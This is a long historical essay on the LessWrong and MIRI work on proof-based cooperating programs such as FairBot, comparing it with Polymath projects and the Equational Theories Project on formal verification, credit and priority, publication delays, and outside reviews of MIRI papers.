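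The outcome of some simple matches depends on whether a bounded agent can prove that its own proof search fails. DBot, for example, defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot with a limit on proof length defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. Whether FairBot cooperates in return depends on whether it can prove, within its limit, that its search against DefectBot fails. Nobody knows whether the match ends in mutual cooperation or a win for FairBot.

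This is compatible with the workshop group's claim, which was only that the theorems hold "with the right parameters". Duclaux and colleagues gave all their programs the same proof system and a common limit. PrudentBot could still run its second test in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so the proof that FairBot's search fails should be short. But somebody has to choose and check the parameters, and the phrase "well-known among logicians" suggested that little work remained.

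### The proof left out for length

Barasz and colleagues also left one result unproved. They claimed that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot can't cooperate with WaitFairBot if K, the level up to which WaitFairBot always defects, is high enough. In a footnote, they wrote that they had tried to include a proof, but that it "ballooned this section out of proportion". They outlined the proof there instead, starting with a folk theorem about models of provability logic and ending with an induction on agents and the parts of their formulas.

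The argument is shorter than the footnote suggests if we use the levels from the earlier examples. Let X be the modal agent, whose move at any level depends only on its opponent's moves at lower levels. Against DefectBot, X defects at every level above some n. Let K be greater than n. WaitFairBot defects against everyone up to level K, so X treats it like DefectBot and defects at level K. But WaitFairBot cooperates at a level only if X has cooperated at every level from K to the one below it. Because X defected at K, WaitFairBot defects at every later level.

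This sketch assumes that the method of levels works, and it relies on the folk theorem for that. Logicians have since justified that part more rigorously. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, to verify that the theorems of Gödel-Löb logic are exactly the formulas that hold in all the relevant models. They also built a tool that takes a formula and either proves it or produces a model where it fails. A later project, *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), also covered Gödel's theorems.

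The workshop group had also confirmed its results by computer, using the program that evaluates matches. This check is good evidence about particular pairs of agents, but a claim about every modal agent and every large K needs a proof.

### Does formalising help?

Other people in the community argued about whether to require formal statements at all. When MIRI opened its research forum to outside contributors in March 2015, it listed as off-topic "anything that cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". A LessWrong reader objected that this seemed to rule out discussing how to formalise something, or working through informal examples to find the principles behind them. They added that the rule "might also encourage cargo cult formalization", meaning work that copies the look of mathematics without the substance. Another reader pointed out that the rule would exclude existing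 AI designs that had no unified formal model.

MIRI changed the rule to discourage "non-technical philosophizing" instead. I think the objection was right, given how the subject had developed. Dai's first post on updateless decision theory relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody could define, so a strict moderator might have closed the thread.

The disagreement continued on LessWrong. One side argued that you can sketch an idea in mathematics as well as in words, and that physicists and economists do it all the time. A critic accepted that you can "doodle" in mathematics, but worried that someone who stumbles on a neat model will start seeing confirmation everywhere and stop asking whether the model makes sense. Another critic complained that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems.

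A proof can't answer that criticism, because a correct theorem may still model the wrong thing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up was artificial, mainly because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and said they had shown only that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much depends on that exchange of code. In their version of the game, a program sees only some evidence about its opponent, such as which family of models it belongs to. They proved that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, leaving aside strategies that choose a program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. The FairBot theorem still holds, but it has little bearing on AI systems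 that can't inspect each other.

### Accepting proofs from strangers

In the first Polymath project, the standard of proof rose as the argument moved from tentative comments to the wiki and then to a paper. Gowers and Tao sorted much of the material. On LessWrong, Slepnev's argument also moved from a post to a draft and then to a paper, but the paper left out the part about length limits, which did not reappear until Critch's work.

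Polymath's method depends on a few people being able to read everything. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, had more than fifty contributors and over twenty million statements to settle, so nobody could read it all. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the participants managed without such readers.

The project was about sets with a single operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements into a third. An equational law is a rule such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, which says that order doesn't matter. The question was which laws imply which others. That law, for example, doesn't imply that brackets don't matter. If x ⋄ y is the average of the numbers x and y, order doesn't matter, but (0 ⋄ 0) ⋄ 4 is 2 and 0 ⋄ (0 ⋄ 4) is 1.

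There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. About 37% of these turned out to be true. The idea came from a question on MathOverflow in July 2023.

Participants proposed and discussed ideas on a chat forum, claimed tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, and submitted their proofs in Lean. An automatic system prevented two people from claiming the same task at once and checked each submission. If Lean accepted a proof, it didn't matter whether the contributor was a professor, an amateur or a piece of software. Bolan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary collaborations, which usually involve fewer than ten people, most of them academics with a shared background, who check each other's work before sending it to a journal.

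The participants didn't have to prove every statement separately. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of the operation turns one result into another. These shortcuts left only 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications to prove directly. Automated provers could handle the implications very quickly, and 524 small multiplication tables refuted more than 13 million false implications. A couple of dozen cases needed special constructions, the hardest of which took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

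They finished the main task on 14 April 2025. For finite sets, they settled every implication except one and its mirror image.

Using Lean still required some trust, because programs outside Lean derived the remaining millions of results from the ones it had checked. More importantly, Lean checks a proof against a statement, and if the statement is wrong, the verified proof is mathematically meaningless. People therefore had to review the definitions and the wording of the theorems. Bolan and colleagues regretted not having more maintainers from the start. For example, participants developed a theory of one basic object before noticing that Lean's standard library already had it.

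Even with good enough software, this method would not have suited the early work on updateless decision theory, because it had no fixed list of statements to check.

### Cooperation by proof in Lean

One participant in the Lean community (2024) chat archive thought it was hopeless to get humans to formalise the classification of finite simple groups because the proof is so long, but expected that AI might soon do a decent job.

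By 2026 AI agents were helping to formalise the results about cooperating programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers nine programs that search for proofs within a length limit. It gives handwritten Lean proofs of the outcomes of all 45 pairings, and an AI system then proved 40 of those outcomes again without help. Another 2026 project, Berns's ModalAgents, formalised the workshop group's modal agents in Lean but, like the original paper, left out proof lengths.

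Duclaux and colleagues included proof lengths. Over about two months, they produced some 159,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by AI agents, and confirmed that FairBot cooperates with its copy when its limit on proof length is high enough. They also found that an example in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, the 2022 paper on programs that read each other's code, was wrong, and they solved one of the paper's open problems.

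The problem was how FairBot would play against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues set up their proof system so that swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

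The argument takes only a few lines, but it depends on that choice of proof system. In a system that treated the two symbols differently, a proof and its mirror image might have different lengths, and one program might find its proof while the other reached its search limit first. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions, but readers still have to judge whether the definitions are reasonable. The formalisation uses only ten beyond those in an existing library of logic.

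## Who was first and who got the credit

Priority and credit were both awkward matters in the work on cooperating programs. LessWrong contributors had reinvented an idea that was almost thirty years old, and the person who then proved something new with it was not an author of the paper that made it known.

### Rediscovering program equilibrium

LessWrong contributors used the name "quining cooperation" for programs that cooperate when they recognise a copy of their own code. In 2012 Slepnev told them that academics had discovered the idea first. He had come across three papers about a month earlier while looking for something else. Moshe Tennenholtz had published the basic idea in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Lance Fortnow's 2009 paper included a way for programs to correlate their moves, much like one Fallenstein had thought of. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had just extended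 the approach to a larger class of functions, including some that no program can compute.

Slepnev had searched the literature before this, but with the wrong keywords. LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, had also searched at Slepnev's request and found nothing. A search for LessWrong's term would probably have missed papers that used Tennenholtz's. Slepnev wrote that the discovery had given him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

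Other commenters had done the same thing in other subjects. One, who had once reinvented a kind of insurance, had been angry the night before to find that an essay on Buddhist philosophy made an argument he had planned to write up. Another said that finding a predecessor always made them happy. They advised reading promising papers for the background discussion rather than the results, since the hard part is finding out what academics call an idea. But they thought the best remedy was to know people in the field, because if you describe your idea to a specialist, they can tell you its name, and you can then search for it.

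LessWrong did have academic readers, and one of them, LaVictoire, had done the search. But he was a mathematician, and the papers were in game theory and computer science. After Slepnev named Tennenholtz, another commenter looked through the papers that cited him and quickly found several more, though Slepnev thought they had little to do with programs reading each other's code.

Much of what MathOverflow users do is tell people what is already known, and more than half the responses in Martin and Pease's sample cited something. Large Polymath projects also benefited from participants who knew of earlier work. Polymath8 set out in 2013 to improve Yitang Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Ten people who took part or followed along described the experience in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). Participants used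 Bessel functions, a standard family of functions in physics and engineering, to solve an optimisation problem. Somebody soon pointed out that three other mathematicians had already solved it, and that there was earlier unpublished work. Tao thought this was one of the benefits of having so many participants. The benefit depends on who the participants are, though. LessWrong's readers had been discussing copy-recognising programs for at least two years without anybody mentioning Tennenholtz.

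Some commenters blamed the site's low opinion of universities, which they traced to Yudkowsky. One commenter defended that opinion after skimming hundreds of psychology papers and finding most of them worthless, but added that he knew of nobody outside academia who was better at solving unfamiliar problems.

The discovery also contributed to an argument about how impressive the group's results were. Slepnev took some encouragement from the papers, because academics had evidently thought cooperation with an exact copy worth writing about, and it is one of the simplest applications of updateless decision theory. Another commenter warned that a problem can stay open because hardly anyone has tried it. He suggested measuring difficulty by multiplying the number of people working on a problem by the logarithm of the time it has been open. The reply was that doubling the people should count for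 about as much as doubling the time, so it made no sense to take the logarithm of only one. The formula was poor, but the warning also applies to priority, since being the first to prove something means less if only a handful of people had ever considered the question.

### What the earlier papers contained

The second search went much better. In their paper on FairBot and PrudentBot, Barasz, LaVictoire and four colleagues traced the copy-recognising program to McAfee and Howard in the 1980s. Caspar Oesterheld dates McAfee's version to 1984 and Howard's to 1988 in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, and adds that Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in a 1998 book, six years before Tennenholtz. Howard had found it independently of McAfee, so the LessWrong contributors were not the first to miss a predecessor. Part of the reason may be that McAfee's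 paper was hard to find, since Oesterheld cites a copy on McAfee's own website and no journal.

The older literature also covered some questions that LessWrong had been working on. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore considered players who exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game. He thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational even with this exchange, but he wanted a rational player to be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. Nesov had the same aim when he tried to take advantage of "cooperating rocks". In the early 1990s Luca Anderlini and David Canning published results showing obstacles to finding a best program. In 2009 Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz addressed how to make cooperation safe against groups of defectors. Slepnev got this problem wrong in his post on fair division, and reading their paper might have prevented the mistake.

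Cooperation by Löb's theorem was new. In 2012 Slepnev believed that academics had found neither this nor the formal versions of updateless decision theory, but he had little confidence left in his own searches and asked another reader to look. Later work supports him. When Critch proved his version for programs with limited resources, he pointed out that the equilibria of Tennenholtz and Fortnow relied on checking whether two programs were identical. The closest academic attempt that Barasz and colleagues describe was by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge in 2011, who let each player's strategy depend on the other's move and looked for pairs of moves consistent with both strategies. Often there were several such pairs, or none, so the method didn't always determine a program's move. Two FairBots also seem to have two consistent outcomes, and Löb's theorem shows which one occurs.

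### Slepnev and the FairBot paper

Slepnev is not one of the paper's six authors, but his name appears in it four times. According to a footnote in the introduction, he proved the main result about FairBot in an unpublished draft, and the authors reproduce his proof with permission. The paper credits him again just before the theorem and lists the draft in its references. The acknowledgments name him among fifteen people, along with Dai, Drescher and Nesov, and also thank LessWrong's readers as a group.

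The paper doesn't explain why, but there is a reasonable case for it. The authors developed the project at MIRI's April 2013 workshop, and most of the paper covers material that wasn't in Slepnev's draft, including PrudentBot, the general theory of modal agents and the obstacles to finding a best one. A mathematician whose theorem is used in a paper normally gets a citation to their own publication rather than co-authorship.

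The paper by Barasz and colleagues was the first formal publication of Slepnev's theorem, so people who wanted to cite the theorem cited them. Slepnev could have prevented this by finishing his draft, which he had been posting in sections the year before. Barasz and colleagues could also have given readers a source to look up. A later forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, points out that the paper cites Slepnev but not his 2010 LessWrong post, which was public and dated. LaVictoire's LessWrong announcement of the preprint did credit that post with introducing FairBot.

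Crediting the post is reasonable because its program, though defined differently, behaves exactly as FairBot does. The program based on Payor's lemma does too. *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether only one program of this kind cooperates with itself and can't be exploited. A commenter working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found others, including one that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this new program, so the two programs are not equivalent.

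Oesterheld wrote in a 2022 note that Barasz and colleagues were the first to publish the program, but that it "originated from unpublished work by Slepnev". He still labeled the statement that two such programs cooperate "Barasz et al., 2014", and his reference list has no entry for Slepnev, so a citation count would miss Slepnev's contribution. Oesterheld called the program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of opponent cooperation"), a name he took from Critch, to avoid confusion with a different FairBot that Oesterheld had invented.

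Citation habits also affected how the six authors shared the credit. They listed themselves alphabetically, as is usual in pure mathematics, so the paper became known as "Barasz et al.", although alphabetical order doesn't show who contributed the most. Oesterheld notes that a workshop published a version with the names in a different order. That version lists LaVictoire first.

### Ideas with no public date

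The date on Slepnev's 2010 post at least shows when he had the idea. Contributors who worked in private left outsiders less evidence of when they had theirs. When Dai published his first version of updateless decision theory, Yudkowsky replied that Dai had found the central idea of his own unpublished theory. Nobody reading the thread could check how much of that theory Yudkowsky had worked out, although Dai and the other contributors seem to have believed him.

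The private decision theory list caused the same difficulty. Slepnev brought "agent simulates predictor" to LessWrong thirteen months after Drescher had proposed it on the list, and the problem is credited to Drescher because people on the list said it was his. The earliest public description of Dai's UDT2 is also by Slepnev, so a historian using only the open web might conclude that Slepnev had invented it.

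These contributors were generous with credit, and no serious quarrel over priority came out of the list. But they relied on generosity to settle questions that are settled elsewhere by dates and public messages. This would have been harder in a larger group, or if jobs had depended on who was first.

### Handles and points

Much of LessWrong's early work appeared under pseudonyms, but contributors can still get credit for it. Slepnev gives his real name beside "cousin_it" on his LessWrong profile, so anyone can connect him with the 2010 post. Claiming credit is harder for readers who never made the connection public. The person who spotted the missing prime mark in MIRI's draft on probability is known in that thread only as tickli, and would have to prove that the account is theirs before listing the correction on a CV.

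Polymath8 had pseudonymous contributors too. The project's wiki page, *Bounded gaps between primes*, has a table that credits each improvement to whoever found it. Participants were trying to lower k, the size of a certain pattern of whole numbers, and the bound on prime gaps that results from it. On 12 June 2013 the table gives joint credit for a k of 22,951 to Tao, a Fields medallist, and a contributor known only as v08ltu. It then credits Gergely Harcos, a professor in Budapest, with lowering k by two, to 22,949, and Wouter Castryck, a Belgian postdoc, with a bound of 249,180.

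Users of LessWrong and MathOverflow could also collect points. MathOverflow encourages real names, so users can often see their colleagues' reputation scores, while votes on LessWrong more often went to pseudonyms. These points are hard to use elsewhere. Some LessWrong contributors benefited because the right people read their posts. Fallenstein and LaVictoire went from posting on the site to attending MIRI's workshop, and then co-authored a paper.

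A difficulty similar to the one over Slepnev's post arose on MathOverflow. About a week after Zhang's preprint came out, Mark Lewko remarked in passing on the site that replacing one crude estimate would lower the bound from 70,000,000 to 63,374,611. A week later, Timothy Trudgian posted a short preprint with another easy change that lowered it to 59,874,594. The Polymath retrospective names both men and describes both improvements, but its reference list includes Trudgian's preprint and not Lewko's comment. Authors can cite a forum comment or just mention it, but only a formal reference reliably shows up in citation counts.

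### D. H. J. Polymath

Gowers dealt with authorship before the first Polymath project had produced any mathematics. Oxford University Press' *The final piece of the puzzle* recounts that the last of his original twelve rules was to publish any paper under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion, even if a few people had supplied most of the ideas. The pseudonym was D. H. J. Polymath, after the density Hales-Jewett theorem. The general rules on the polymath blog later explained that one name for everybody was the simplest solution, because the question of how much each person had contributed seemed "impossible to answer with any degree of objectivity".

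Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether someone who asked a good question on the second day deserves to be an author. If the FairBot paper had followed it, the shared name would have covered Slepnev, Nesov and the readers who corrected them, with a link to the threads. Barasz and Herreshoff, who wrote the program that helped the group find PrudentBot, would not have been named on the title page.

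Oxford University Press says that later projects kept to the rule, but there were exceptions. Polymath4's partial result on finding large primes came out under the names of Tao, Ernest Croot and Harald Helfgott. The participants in Polymath8 meant to publish their retrospective as D. H. J. Polymath, but the journal asked for their real names and affiliations. When Polymath7 stalled, the mathematician Siudeja used some of its ideas in a separate paper, with the participants' permission.

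The pseudonym did not remove competition, either. Tao was busy with a long project of his own when people began lowering Zhang's bound, but he kept returning to the bound because ten minutes' work might briefly give him the "world record". The wiki's table listed those records by name, so participants got some individual credit during the project and gave it up only on the finished paper.

Some mathematicians worried that such a prominent project would scare others away from the subject. Tao thought it had not, since people outside the project kept publishing. One of them was James Maynard, who had just finished graduate school and meant to avoid competing with the project. While looking through his old ideas, he found a simpler method that reduced the gap from the project's 4,680 to 600. Tao had been reaching similar conclusions independently, though without Maynard's exact numbers. Maynard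 and the Polymath group agreed to publish separately, then worked together on a second phase, Polymath8b, which reduced the gap to 246. Maynard got credit for his breakthrough under his own name because he wrote it up alone; if he had posted the idea in a blog comment six months earlier, it might have become part of a paper by D. H. J. Polymath.

### The risk to junior researchers

Maynard didn't have a permanent job when he joined the second phase, and he knew that a hiring committee might give him little credit for the work. He was happy to accept this because the project was so closely tied to a paper he already had. He also made sure to keep other work going. Few junior researchers who join such a project have already published a breakthrough on the same problem, so his experience isn't much of a guide for them.

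Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, is a better example. He joined Polymath8 before he had tenure, assuming that the time he spent on it might never count towards tenure. The project kept a list of participants, but he didn't know whether his tenure committee, or even his colleagues, would treat being on the list as co-authorship. Participants had too many levels of involvement, from making a few comments to writing half the paper, for the list to settle this, and Polymath had no project leader to decide who was an author, unlike projects in some sciences. Nielsen didn't consider himself a full participant in the first phase, where he had mostly corrected small errors and asked questions. He considered himself a co-author of the second, although he was content for D. H. J. Polymath to have all the credit.

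Working in public also exposed people's mistakes. Pace Nielsen found out how many mathematicians were reading his comments, including the wrong ones, when some who knew him said they were impressed by his bravery. In an ordinary collaboration, nobody outside would have seen those comments. Harcos posted several proofs of an inequality before finding out that it was false. He didn't regret it, but as an established researcher he had less to lose. Some of his colleagues told him not to put much effort into a paper under a pseudonym, yet he got far more attention for Polymath8 than for his other work. For a couple of months, people greeted him by asking for the current record on prime gaps.

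Being on the list could also feel like a responsibility. A pseudonym makes it easier to share the credit for a paper like this, but somebody still has to vouch for all of it. Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, was formally a participant, so he thought he ought to read the whole paper, which ran to 163 pages when the participants first put it together. He meant to skim it but ended up checking every line and recalculating every constant. He found one small mathematical error, and the referees later found a few more. Castryck was less comfortable. He had worked on a single part of the problem and did not understand every detail of the rest, which seemed wrong for a supposed co-author.

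In October 2017 a supervisor wrote on the polymath blog that one of their PhD students wanted to join a project, but that they were reluctant to encourage it. The supervisor complained that two people in a recent project had benefited from the online discussion and posted a paper with the same title as the project, and that nobody else got any credit. Tao agreed that this was unfortunate, but he thought it was worse when people used ideas from a workshop talk without saying so, because Polymath comments are timestamped and can prove who said something first. In his experience, other experts noticed who had contributed, even when those people were not listed as authors.

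Tao's answer works well for priority but less well for jobs. The comments can settle a dispute if somebody has a reason to read them, but a hiring committee with two hundred applications probably won't read a few thousand blog comments about prime numbers. Recognition by experts helps more, particularly if one of them writes the candidate's reference. The LessWrong contributors had less of both advantages, because few academics knew their subject and some of their best discussions had taken place where no one could look them up.

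### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In Polymath5, a group did part of the work and one person finished it. The project worked on a question from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. You pick a step length, say 3, and add up the terms in positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, stopping wherever you like. Erdős asked whether every sequence has sums of this kind that are as far from zero as you want. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, and so on, adding up all the terms never takes you beyond 1, but a step of 2 picks out only the −1s, so the total keeps falling. Other sequences keep the sums small for longer, but none can keep every sum between −2 and 2 for more than 1,160 terms.

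The participants worked on this in 2010 without solving it. Five years later, Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, proved that the answer is yes. His proof has three main parts, and he credits two of them to Polymath5 in the paper's abstract:

- Polymath5 had shown that it was enough to deal with random sequences that respect multiplication, meaning that the value at position 6 is the value at position 2 times the value at position 3, and so on.
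- A recent theorem of Tao's own implied that any counterexample of this kind would have to look very much like one of a few well-understood, nearly periodic patterns.
- An argument from Polymath5, which Tao extended, showed that the sums still grow without limit in those cases.

Tao also had help from outside the project. He had recently written a paper with Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, and Uwe Stroinski suggested that it might be related to Erdős's problem. Tao thanked Stroinski, Gowers and some anonymous commenters on his blog.

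An Oxford University Press essay uses the case, in which nobody behaved badly, to ask who should get the credit for a solution pieced together by several people. It expects history to record simply that Tao solved the problem. That summary would be understandable, since the group had been stuck for years and Tao supplied the theorem that let it make progress again. But it would leave out the people who did the other two parts, as the name "Polymath5" already does.

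Like Polymath5, Slepnev supplied a proof for a paper by other people, who openly acknowledged it, and later writers mostly cited the paper. But a footnote in Tao's paper leads readers to the Polymath5 wiki, where they can read the original argument. The FairBot paper's reference to Slepnev's proof contains only his name, a title and the words "unpublished draft".

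## From posts to papers, and what outside reviewers said

Slepnev never finished his paper, but other people got his theorem and several related results from the forums into print, which usually took years. In the table, each delay runs from the first public post on the subject to the last date in the row.

| Result | First post | Paper | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by proof | Slepnev's puzzle, 2010 | Preprint, June 2013; workshop paper, 2014 | About 4 years |
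| Löb's theorem with a length limit | Dai's question to Slepnev, 2010 | Preprint, February 2016; *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, April 2019 | About 9 years |
| Logical induction | Christiano's problem, December 2013 | MIRI working paper, September 2016 | Under 3 years |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | Dai's first version of UDT, August 2009 | MIRI release, April 2017; *The Journal of Philosophy*, May 2020 | Nearly 11 years |
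| *Functional Decision Theory* | The same post by Dai, August 2009 | Preprint, October 2017; a philosophy journal rejected the paper | Over 8 years |

Journals caused only part of the delay. Critch posted the first version of his preprint on 12 February 2016 and the fifth on 24 August, and the journal put the finished article online on 2 April 2019. MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* as its newest publication in its *April 2017 Newsletter* (2017). It reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy had accepted* the paper, which came out the following May. Each paper took about three years to go from first release to journal publication. The wait before first release was longer, with more than five years between Dai's question about proof lengths and Critch's preprint, and more than seven between Dai's first version of UDT and *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

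The first Polymath project had a draft paper eight months after Gowers posted the problem. Later projects published less reliably. Of the sixteen that had started by 2021, Gargiulo and colleagues studied five that had led to peer-reviewed papers. The count could be six if it included Polymath7, which stalled but supplied ideas for Siudeja's separate paper. It could also be lower, because Polymath5's paper was Tao's own and came out of a proof he found five years after the group stopped. Still, when a Polymath project succeeded, the participants knew what to do next. Gowers's rules covered publication, and any editor in the field could see why a new proof of a known theorem was worth printing. The LessWrong contributors also had to persuade editors that their question was worth asking.

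### What changed in the writing

Slepnev's 2010 post began with a puzzle about a single program, but LaVictoire and colleagues began the workshop paper with an older argument from game theory. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport had argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since they will reason their way to the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The workshop paper presents FairBot as a way to make that intuition exact. It keeps PrudentBot but leaves out TrollBot and WaitFairBot, so someone who read only this version would not learn how hard it is to say which program is best. Of the six people who wrote it, only Christiano gave a university address. Two were at MIRI and three at companies, one of them Google.

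Critch described his theorem differently to different readers. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, on his blog, he told people who already knew these programs that unlimited computing power didn't cause their odd behaviour. In the preprint's abstract, he stressed what the theorem meant for games between agents that can write proofs about each other. The abstract of the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), starts with proof systems that have limited resources, and its examples are ones that readers of a logic journal would have recognised at once, namely theorem provers and software for verifying programs.

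Levinstein and Soares (2020) dropped the word "fatal" from the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* before publication. In a manuscript, they had written that the two standard decision theories "both face fatal counterexamples". The change is small but sensible, since defenders of each theory deny that the counterexamples are fatal, and some of them referee for philosophy journals. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher, had presented the paper at three universities and a workshop on formal epistemology in 2017.

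The paper on functional decision theory changed its ideas the most to suit its readers, and it was the one that was not accepted. Functional decision theory is MIRI's name for the family of theories that includes UDT. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger explained that the paper was meant to start closing the gap between MIRI and mainstream philosophers, and that it "brushed a lot of the interesting details under the rug". It presents the family as a single theory because philosophers group theories more coarsely than MIRI does, and it uses terms from causal decision theory because that seemed easier to follow. Soares recalled that Dai had declined to be a co-author partly because he disagreed with this causal approach.

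Scott Garrabrant separated three questions that the paper treats as one. Should you think of yourself as an algorithm or as one physical object? Should you evaluate a choice by what it would cause, or by what you would expect if you learned you had made it? And should you decide using everything you know, or as you would have wanted to before you knew it? He thought the paper was really about the first. MIRI had meant to leave the second open, but Bensinger conceded that the paper didn't make this clear, and these omissions drew objections.

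Much of the theory stayed on the forums. The FDT paper, for example, cites Dai's rules as "Dai (2009)", which is a LessWrong post. Slepnev's draft and UDT2 never reached a journal either.

MIRI's researchers also had reasons for not caring much about journals. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that MIRI looked for problems that established fields had passed over because the usual methods didn't suit them. He called this picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches, and thought such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia". An appendix quotes Yudkowsky, who was suspicious of difficult proofs because he thought a hard-looking result usually meant MIRI was still confused. He expected that the ideas that eventually mattered would take three paragraphs to explain, and that any reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would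 think "Oh I could have thought of that."

He may be right about how good ideas look in hindsight. But reviewers also say this about ideas that are just easy, so if he is right, a bad review is little evidence for or against an idea.

When MIRI did publish, it chose venues in the field each paper's technique came from. By 2016 its researchers had papers in the proceedings of conferences on theorem proving, logic and rationality, uncertainty in AI, and artificial general intelligence. Referees there could check the methods, but most would have been new to the problem that motivated the work.

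### Open Philanthropy's reviewers

The most thorough outside review of this work came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that in 2016 was considering giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked for MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months and got five. Eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) took part in the reviews, along with four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

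Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since the grant would have paid for more of them. The request also excluded most of what Christiano had written with MIRI. The fifth result was logical induction, which nobody had written up yet. MIRI thought it more impressive than its older work but wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, and no outside academic did.

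The public record, Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), contains nine reviews, five by academics and four by advisers. The three papers were these:

- Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar extended the proof assistant HOL so that it could reason about its own proofs. This bears on the Löbian obstacle, which stops a system from fully trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Their method assumes the existence of some extremely large infinite sets. A system that assumes n + 1 of them can show that whatever follows from assuming n is true, so it can trust a successor that assumes one fewer, and so on for n generations.
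- Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares gave an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. As it runs, the probabilities increasingly respect the logical relations between the statements.
- Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor studied how to predict the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.

One academic found gaps in the proofs of the paper on delayed answers. One step applies a bound that holds for any fixed number to a number that is random. The reviewer showed why this is invalid. Suppose you have proved that a random total is unlikely to reach M. If you could then set M equal to the total itself, you would have "proved" that something certain to happen is unlikely. The reviewer suspected that the result was true and that a careful author could repair the proof with considerable effort.

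Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications that were added to a new version of the preprint. Before the reviews, he had written that he would be quite surprised if anybody said this paper's result was incorrect. Strictly, nobody did, since the reviewer objected to the argument and not the theorem. But LessWrong readers tended to skip routine steps like this one, and only a specialist who had been asked to check the proof questioned it.

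The two academics who reviewed that paper disagreed about almost everything else. One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two to write them up correctly, while the other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The first listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed answers and said two of them already allowed the delays to grow without limit, but the second believed nobody had studied unlimited delays before.

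They did agree that the setting was very hard to say anything useful about. If the nth answer takes about eⁿ steps to arrive, then after T steps you have seen only about log T answers, too few to learn much from. The first reviewer wondered why the paper hadn't used the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters who have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper includes an example designed to defeat it. A coin toss fixes the outcomes of a whole batch of predictions, but you see them only when the batch ends, and each batch is much longer than the last. After a long batch of heads, the forecaster who always says "heads" has an excellent record. The standard method therefore gives that forecaster heavy weight throughout the next, even longer batch, although the coin is as likely to have come up tails.

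The HOL paper did much better, though it had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone qualified. The reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer's main complaint was that it included no example of a program approving its own update. One of the advisers called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Soares had given it only a 10% chance of a good outside review, his second-lowest figure for the four papers.

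Reviewers accepted the mathematics in the paper on probabilities for mathematical statements but didn't see what it was for. Its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, so the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. One academic also noted that if you stop it early, you probably can't tell how close you are to the final answer. The same academic, who had looked at two or three other MIRI papers, wrote that these were smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". Another reviewer wanted a natural example where the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't.

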